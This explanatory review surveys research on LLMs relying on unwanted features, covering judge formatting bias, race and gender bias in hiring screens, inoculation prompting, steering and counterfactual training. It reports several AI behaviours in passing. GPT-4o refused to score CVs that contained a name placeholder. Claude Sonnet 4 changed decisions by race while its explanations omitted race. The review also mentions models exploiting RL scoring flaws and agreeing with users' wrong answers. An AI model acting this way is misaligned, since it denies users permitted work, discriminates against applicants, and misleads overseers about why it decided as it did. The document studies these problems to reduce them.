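With a simple prompt, the scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, which is +0.14 on the same scale. GPT-4o's preference was therefore no stronger than theirs, but the other four models' were much stronger. The human figure is rough because one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

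Part of the preference may be reasonable, since headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose the formatted answer to maths questions, but on creative writing Gemini's score was only +0.25 and Claude's was zero. The human comparison has only 30 pairs, too few to test this explanation topic by topic.

### Better agreement with people does not mean less bias

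Soumik compared several ways of improving the judges' verdicts:

- **Rubric.** The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and gives its verdict separately.
- **Step-by-step analysis.** The judge writes out a comparison before its verdict.
- **Position swap.** The judge sees the pair twice, in opposite orders. If its two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.
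- **Combined.** The judge receives one prompt with both the rubric and the request for analysis, again in both orders.

The table compares the simple prompt with the combined strategy. Agreement is the share of 400 ordinary answer pairs on which the judge's verdict matched a human verdict. Length bias works like the formatting score, and a positive value means the judge preferred a padded version of the same answer.

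| Judge | Agreement, simple | Agreement, combined | Length bias, simple | Length bias, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |

Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, the largest gain, but its formatting bias also rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting bias barely moved, from +0.76 to +0.74, and Llama's fell from +0.40 to +0.35. In four of the five judges, the combined strategy also shifted the length score toward longer answers. (One of the paper's summaries says that all the judges preferred concise answers, but with the simple prompt only Claude clearly did.)

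A judge can agree with people more often and still be as biased as before, because most ordinary pairs differ in content as well as presentation. Some of the gain in agreement may also come from how the study counts ties. People called a tie on 24% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie on 4% with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined one, so the combined prompt gave it more chances to match a human tie. This can't explain Claude's gain, since its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

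Step-by-step analysis alone reduced the formatting bias most, from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude, but both scores were still far above the human score of +0.14. The position swap changed the bias by at most 0.06, as expected, because it corrects a preference for whichever answer comes first, and these judges had almost none. A judge that favours formatting picks the formatted answer in both orders, so the swap does not change the result.

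Soumik also used 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. The combined strategy, which had done best on ordinary pairs, lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. LLMBar has no ties, so a verdict that changed when the answers were swapped counted as an error.

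Even with a rubric, the judge model still determines how much each criterion affects the verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges scored answers on five criteria and gave an overall verdict. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while conciseness correlated only weakly. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, since a judge might give a high style score to any answer it rates highly overall. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites other work in which judges often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

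### Telling the judge to ignore a feature

Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but none of the strategies in the paper includes that instruction. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this kind of warning on three newer judges. Each pair contained a correct answer and a wrong one with an appealing feature, such as greater length, textbook formatting or fabricated citations. The standard prompt already asked the judge to avoid bias in general. The warning named the specific bias and explained it, for example that "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong".

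Yin and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which the judge checked its first verdict for the named bias and then decided again. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with the standard prompt, the warning and the second pass, in that order.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 |
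| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

The warning made almost no difference for length or formatting. The judges had little room to improve on formatting, but Gemma had plenty of room to improve on length and did slightly worse with the warning. The length questions were maths problems, so some of Gemma's errors may have been mistakes in arithmetic, which a warning about length could not correct. The study did not test such problems without the length difference, so it does not show how often Gemma gets them wrong anyway.

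The second pass helped more, perhaps because the judge reasoned in writing and could recheck the sums. Naming length also helped, at least for Claude, which scored 98.6% when the second pass named it and 94.8% when the second pass asked only about "any systematic bias".

The warning raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points against fabricated citations. A citation is normally good evidence, so a warning that it may be fake gives the judge useful information, whereas a judge checking a sum already has better evidence than formatting. However, the warning also said that an answer could be correct even if it sounded casual or unsure. The researchers had rewritten the correct answers to sound that way, so the warning nearly described them.

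Another problem with all of these tests is that the appealing feature always belonged to the wrong answer. A judge that always rejected answers with citations would have scored 100%, so the gains don't show whether the judges learned to ignore citations or to penalize them. Schoch and Ji's reversed demonstrations caused a similar overcorrection, teaching a model the opposite length bias.

The same ambiguity may explain a result in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added to each question a false claim that most people preferred the wrong answer. On one set of answer pairs, this lowered the average accuracy of five judges from 64% to 47%. An instruction to resist popular opinion and other irrelevant cues raised it to 66%, and five worked examples raised it to 74%.

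With worked examples, the judges scored higher than they had with no false claim, although their scores without one ranged from 63% to 71% across the paper's experiments. In the worked example that Wang and colleagues print, the majority is wrong. The judges may have learned from such examples to reject the majority's answer, which would raise their scores on this test but lower them whenever the majority was right. The same kind of examples raised average accuracy by only 4 points on chemistry questions with ten options, where rejecting the majority's answer still leaves nine others.

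Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, avoided this problem by having judges score each text separately. They rewrote each of 600 research ideas in several styles, such as wordy or overconfident, while keeping the content the same. They measured style sensitivity as the average difference between an idea's score in one of these styles and its score in a neutral paraphrase. Prompting the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring did not reduce this sensitivity. Its average over four general-purpose judges rose from 0.566 to 0.581.

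The average hides opposite changes in individual models. When the judges saw no background literature, the prompt lowered style sensitivity from 0.487 to 0.257 in DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised it from 0.308 to 0.484 in Qwen3.5 27B. Qwen also became better at recognising good content, giving the stronger version of an idea the higher score in 76% of comparisons, up from 51%. A judge that gives every idea the same score has no style sensitivity, but it also can't tell good ideas from bad. Constant answers complicate feature accuracy in a similar way. Qwen may have begun to use more of the scale, which would increase its response to both style and content.

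### Hiring prompts that work until the details become realistic

Shortcuts can do more harm in hiring, where the unwanted feature can be an applicant's race or gender rather than an answer's formatting. Developers have worked hard to stop models from using these features, and earlier studies found that a short instruction against discrimination nearly eliminated the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an instruction still works when the prompt is more like one an employer would use.

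In one study, researchers gave models real CVs from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model had to say whether the employer should interview the candidate. The researchers measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates. Since the CVs were otherwise identical, any gap must come from the name or pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness.

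The realistic version added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White candidates, averaged over the four instructions, with Meta as the company. The last column shows the results when the model's internal activations were also edited.

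| Model | Simple prompt | With company details | With details and internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of roughly 7 to 9 points with the same details. The models generally favoured women too, usually by less. When given the one instruction of the four that explicitly prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups, Gemini still recommended interviews for 52.9% of Black candidates and 42.1% of White ones. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this, but the bias was similar after they were removed.

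Asking the models to reason briefly before answering reduced the gaps to between 0 and 4 points. The gaps widened again, to about 5 to 8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only the strongest candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Acceptance rates may partly explain the difference between the simple and realistic prompts. With the simple prompt, Mistral recommended interviews for 87% of candidates, so most CVs were well above its threshold and a slight preference could change few decisions. With Meta's details it accepted 40%, which probably left many more candidates near the threshold. Gemma 3 12B's rate also fell, from 86% to 54%, while the two models with smaller gaps still accepted about 80%. The company details may therefore have exposed an existing preference.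 But GPT-4o accepted only about 75% of candidates with the simple prompt and had a racial gap of about 1 point, so high acceptance rates can't explain all of the small gaps.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that anti-bias prompts are fragile. In realistic prompts, the bias persisted despite the instructions. Every reported run included one, so the results don't show how much the instructions reduced the bias. It might have been much larger without them.

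### Editing what the model represents

The internal edit changes how the model represents race and gender while it reads the prompt. It needs access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. For race, it works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on artificial decision problems about Black and White people and average its activations for each group, at every layer.
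2. They subtract one average from the other and rescale the difference to obtain a direction *u*, along which the two groups' activations differ.
3. They measure how far each group's average lies along *u* and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a CV, they move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If the two averages lie at 2 and 4 along *u*, the midpoint is 3, and activations at 4.6 and 1.5 both move to 3. Two CVs that suggested different races now have the same value along *u*, while the rest of each activation is unchanged. Ordinary activation steering adds the same amount to both activations, so the difference between them would remain.

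The edit also worked when the researchers replaced the names with a less direct cue, each candidate's affiliation with a historically Black or predominantly White university. The average racial gap reached 7.6 points without the edit and stayed below 2.5 points with it, even though the edit's direction came from artificial text about other decisions. A university may also signal other things, such as prestige, but the edit targeted race, so its success suggests that race accounted for a large part of the effect.

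The paper's statement that bias always stayed below 2.5% after the edit is true of averages over the four instructions, but not of every instruction. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, compared with 3.6 before, though an increase this small could be chance. The same model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

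### Removing the name

An employer using a commercial model usually can't edit its activations but can delete the applicant's name before the model sees the CV. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting the name with giving the model an instruction. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 CVs from 1 to 10 under twelve pairs of male and female names. The prompts were in Japanese, and the CVs were American ones that Claude had converted to the standard Japanese format.

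In a study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the model was instructed to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, the gap was 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant change. Given the study's margin of uncertainty, the instruction is unlikely to have reduced the gap by more than about two-fifths, but it may have had a modest effect. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

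Removing the name reduced the gap almost to zero. This was inevitable because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name, so the two prompts were identical without it. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but not that deleting names would be enough for real applicants, whose gender may also be apparent from a school, a club or a period of parental leave. In Karvonen and Marks's study, universities were a similar cue for race.

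The software deleted each name by replacing it with a placeholder for a private person, which unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the CVs containing the placeholder. Hoffstedde and colleagues therefore left GPT-4o out of the results for this condition.

### What differs from the laboratory tests

In Si and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrations had two valid readings, and a model that classified by sentiment was following one of them. A hiring prompt specifies that the task is to judge qualifications, and several of the instructions prohibit the use of race. The unwanted feature still influences the answer, as word overlap did when it was already clear that GPT-5.1's task was inference.

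The influence is also much smaller than that of sentiment in the review task, where text-davinci-002 followed sentiment on 98% of the reviews after eight examples indicating that it should use punctuation. A model that decided by race alone would interview every candidate from one group and none from the other, a gap of 100 points. The largest average in Karvonen and Marks's table is 11.6, so most decisions still depended on other information in the prompt. A hiring prompt can therefore succeed on most CVs and still leave a disparity that affects many people when an employer screens thousands of applicants.

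Formatting seems to matter most when answers are similar in quality, just as a name matters most for candidates near the threshold. Soumik's pairs had identical content, so formatting could decide the verdict without overriding a difference in quality. When one answer was wrong, Yin and colleagues' judges usually chose the correct one despite its plain formatting, though the two studies used different models.

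The request is also different. Si and colleagues asked for a feature that a model could check in one step, such as the final punctuation mark. A model that judges answers or screens applicants has to ignore one feature while weighing many others, which it can't do with a single check. This may be why a prompt can describe the unwanted feature perfectly and still have little effect, while removing the feature from the text or the activations works even if the model would have disregarded the instruction.

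Despite these differences, whether a prompt worked depended on the feature in both settings. Label words switched text-davinci-002 from sentiment to source but not to punctuation, and Yin and colleagues' warnings worked against fabricated citations but not against length. A user therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked for one shortcut will work for another, or will keep working once the prompt contains more detail. The user can check this with the matched-pair method, by running the complete prompt on the same CV under two names, or on the same answer in two formats, and counting how often the decision changes.

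## What changes the preference when a prompt does not?

If a prompt fails the matched-pair test, the user can train the model further, change its activations as it runs, or measure the feature with other software. Training examples, like demonstrations in a prompt, often fit an unwanted feature as well as the intended one, so training can fail for the same reason a prompt does.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

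Inoculation prompting deals with this problem by requesting the shortcut during training and leaving the request out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. A list of topics followed each review, which made the link easier to learn. The test reviews reversed the link, so a model that relied on the shortcut would give a 3 or 4 to a complaint about ambiance that might deserve a 1.

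The inoculated models were trained on the same reviews and scores, but each training prompt included a sentence about the link, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The researchers removed this sentence for the test.

They report accuracy on the reversed reviews in charts without exact figures, averaged over at least ten training runs. Ordinary training on the linked reviews lowered accuracy, and the best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the loss. Telling an ordinarily trained model at test time that scores run from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" made only a small difference, substantially less than even the worst inoculation prompt. Training prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than those that named ambiance. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and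 colleagues, likewise found that prompts describing the unwanted behaviour worked and an irrelevant one did not.

### Why the request has the opposite effect

Training changes a model to the extent that its answers differ from the training data. If the prompt already makes the model score ambiance reviews higher, Wichers and colleagues argue, there is less pressure for the model to learn to do so without being asked. Their mathematical sketch of this idea amounts to

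$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + k\,(r^{*} - r_{\text{prompt}})$$

*r* is how much the model relies on the shortcut. The "before" and "after" values are for an ordinary prompt, before and after training. *r*\* is the reliance that the training data reward. *r* with the subscript "prompt" is the untrained model's reliance when it reads the inoculation prompt. The factor *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

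Suppose reliance runs from 0 to 100, the untrained model is at 10, the data reward a reliance of 80, and *k* is 1. Ordinary training raises reliance by 70 points, to 80. If the inoculation prompt raises reliance to 70 before training, training adds the remaining 10 points, and the model ends at 20 under an ordinary prompt. If the prompt is instead a sentence about shoe size, the untrained model stays at 10, so training again raises reliance to 80.

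The formula predicts that prompts which elicit more of the shortcut before training should protect better against it. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 in the ambiance experiment, but weaker in other tasks, at 0.57 to 0.69. Measuring elicitation gives developers an easy way to compare candidate prompts before training, though a less reliable one where the correlation is weaker. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

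Inoculation can also suppress a trait the user wants. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini was trained on answers that were playful and brief. A prompt asking for brevity kept the model from learning brevity, but it still learned to be playful. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already elicited some of the empathy that training was supposed to teach.

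### What inoculation leaves in place

A developer has to know the shortcut before writing the prompt. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this requirement by automatically recovering an unwanted trait from the training data and then keeping fine-tuning from creating new reliance on it. A wrong guess may do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they used inoculation on reviews without the ambiance link.

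The shortcut may also survive but depend on the prompt. When the researchers put the ambiance sentence back at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the sentence. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that other suppressed behaviours were more likely to return when a prompt produced internal activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt.

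*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that statements resembling an inoculation prompt can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite. Telling an inoculated model to ignore ambiance could therefore backfire, though the "regardless of category" instruction slightly improved most of the inoculated models in Wichers and colleagues' experiment.

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper notes that it gives only partial protection when a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored during reinforcement learning.

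The experiment's main limitation as evidence about feature bias is that the ambiance shortcut was new to the model, while the intended feature, sentiment, is one that language models readily use. The experiment shows that inoculation can keep training from creating a preference, but not that it can override one from pretraining, such as text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment over punctuation.

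### Training on data that breaks the link

A more direct approach is to change the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This can take few examples. Well under 1% of the training data was enough for one of Warstadt and colleagues' models.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, break the link without collecting counterexamples. They worked with logic questions, where the answer should depend only on the stated facts and rules but a model may rely on what it knows about the world. Their method has three steps:

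1. GPT-4o mini finds the things and events in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with placeholders. This removes the words that carry associations from pretraining.
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so that no letter can become a new shortcut.
3. The model trains on the rewritten questions. At test time, new questions go through the same rewriting.

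The table gives the percentage of PrOntoQA logic questions that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered correctly without writing out its reasoning. The familiar questions agree with common sense, the counter-intuitive ones conflict with it, and the last set uses meaningless strings such as "xvua" for names.

| Training examples | Method | Familiar | Counter-intuitive | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
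| 100 | Ordinary | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 |
| 100 | Random letters | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| 200 | Ordinary | 100.00 | 62.50 | 70.50 |
| 200 | Random letters | 92.75 | 86.75 | 90.50 |
| 90% of the dataset | Ordinary | 100.00 | 58.00 | 77.25 |
| 90% of the dataset | Random letters | 99.25 | 91.50 | 95.50 |

Adding ordinary training data did not help with the counter-intuitive questions. Familiar questions seem to work like underspecified demonstrations, because both logic and common sense can help predict their answers, no matter how many questions are added.

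Random letters improved accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions by 22 to 34 points. With only 100 training examples, however, they lowered accuracy on the familiar ones by almost 11 points. Gui and Ji report a loss of no more than 3% on familiar questions, but on PrOntoQA that is true only for the full dataset.

Some of the gain may come from rewriting the test questions rather than from training. GPT-4o, with no extra training, scored 67.00% on the counter-intuitive questions and 78.25% when meaningless strings replaced the names. Removing the misleading words helped, much as deleting a name from a CV removed its effect on a hiring score. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, adding examples to the prompt lowered its score on the counter-intuitive questions from 80.25% to 73.50%.

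The method helped less consistently on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect where common sense misled the models less. With 200 training examples and no written reasoning, random letters lowered accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions from 68.85% to 63.75%. When the models also learned to write out their reasoning, random letters raised accuracy on these questions from 68.85% to 79.90%.

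The method adds a call to a second model for every text, both in training and in use. It also requires the user to know which words are irrelevant. That is clear in a logic puzzle, but a review's words carry its sentiment, so replacing them would remove the information a sentiment classifier needs.

### Training a model to learn from arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to label words. It trains a model on demonstrations from many tasks, with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels such as "positive". The model can't work out the task from the labels, so it has to learn from the demonstrations what each symbol stands for. The researchers found that this made models better at following flipped labels, an ability that instruction tuning had weakened in Flan-PaLM.

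Symbol tuning addresses reliance on what labels usually mean, which is a different problem from feature bias. Si and colleagues used bare digits as labels, and text-davinci-002 still classified by sentiment. If a symbol-tuned model was trained mostly on tasks where the symbols stood for sentiment or topic, it may also favor features of that kind in a new prompt.

### The same examples in a prompt and in training

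A user with enough labelled examples could train the model on them instead of putting them in the prompt, which might weaken a default preference more. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using the same examples in the same order. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with one of two made-up labels, "Baz" or "Rud". If the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and the researchers varied its angle. They tested Llama 3 8B with up to 200 examples per label and measured its answers on all 10,000 possible pairs.

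The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but their errors differed. With the examples in the prompt, the model leaned toward classifying by which number was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. The line that best fitted its answers was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60. The fine-tuned model also did better on some angles than others, but its answers leaned less toward 45 degrees. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken a preference from pretraining without removing it.

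The order of the examples in the prompt could also teach the model the wrong rule. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the next label in the sequence, regardless of the numbers. Less regular patterns had little or no effect.

Fine-tuning had a different drawback. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two opposite groups, one per label, while the prompted model kept more information about the individual numbers. Training only a small set of added weights reduced the collapse but didn't prevent it. Confavreux and colleagues predict that fine-tuning may make it harder for a model to apply what it has learned to other tasks. They did not test this prediction or whether the collapse caused the difference in preferences.

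The experiment used numbers instead of meaningful text by design, so it can't show how much training would weaken a preference for sentiment. When adjectives from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers, the prompted model learned more slowly and leaned less toward the 45-degree rule.

### Training can create a shortcut

Further training can also introduce a shortcut the model did not have. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on good answers with DPO and KTO, which learn from both preferred and rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy (%) on normal test questions, first with the pattern in 10% of the training data and then in 90%.

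| Pattern in the preferred answers | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Found only in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Maths solution contains a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

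Ordinary fine-tuning produced the two largest losses, but several patterns did no visible harm. The models may still have learned those patterns. A model that puts the word "the" in every maths solution can still get every sum right, so accuracy would not reveal the habit.

The results also don't establish that DPO and KTO make a model less likely to learn shortcuts than fine-tuning does. The DPO and KTO models trained for one pass through the data at low learning rates, while the fine-tuned models trained for three passes at a rate at least four times as high. The DPO and KTO models may have learned less of the pattern because training changed them less.

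Classifiers face the same risk. *LoRA Users Beware: A Few Spurious Tokens Can Manipulate Your Finetuned Model* (2025) tests it by inserting irrelevant tokens into training texts, including IMDb film reviews, and varying their number, their position and the share of texts that contain them. A developer who trains a model to drop one shortcut should therefore test it on examples that would expose others.

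### Steering toward a different rule

Activation steering needs no training but, like Karvonen and Marks's edit for hiring decisions, it requires access to the model's weights and activations.

The direction also has to represent the classification rule. To make a model classify reviews by punctuation, a user could add the difference between the model's activations when it labels by punctuation and when it labels by sentiment. A direction for "favourable" or "label 1" would not help, because adding it would raise the odds of a 1 for every review, which only moves the cut-off, as calibration does. Bigelow and colleagues built a direction for a rule with flipped labels, from the labels' ordinary meanings to the swapped ones, but did not test rules based on different features of a text.

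The right layer and strength for steering have to be found by experiment. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, so Bigelow and colleagues first searched for the best layer in each model. The strength also had to be moderate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect followed their formula for strengths between −3 and 3 with some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 with others. Well beyond those ranges, scores approached 50% even when the prompt contained many examples, so a score near 50% may mean that the steering was too strong.

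Steering may also have no effect, as with Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The model may represent the concept in a way that adding a vector can't change, or their method may have built a poor vector. The model may also not represent the concept at all, in which case no strength of steering would help.

### Measuring the feature with ordinary code

Simple code can detect some features without a better prompt or a different model. In Python, `review.rstrip().endswith("!")` removes any spaces at the end of a review and checks whether the last character is an exclamation mark. It is right on every review in the running example. Counting words or checking for capital letters is about as easy. Shuieh and colleagues used fixed rules to check whether answers met limits on words and sentence endings, and used GPT-4o mini to judge open-ended answers.

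Code can also handle part of a task. If a restaurant wants to find unfavourable reviews of more than 40 words, a program can count the words and combine the result with the model's sentiment classification. The model then doesn't have to choose between length and sentiment.

When the decision needs more judgment than a fixed rule allows, the program can write the measurement into the prompt, for example "Length: 52 words". Wichers and colleagues' topic lists similarly made ambiance easier for their model to use. Adding the measurement helps if the model has trouble detecting the feature. The model may still give it too little weight, so the user would have to test it like any other prompt change.
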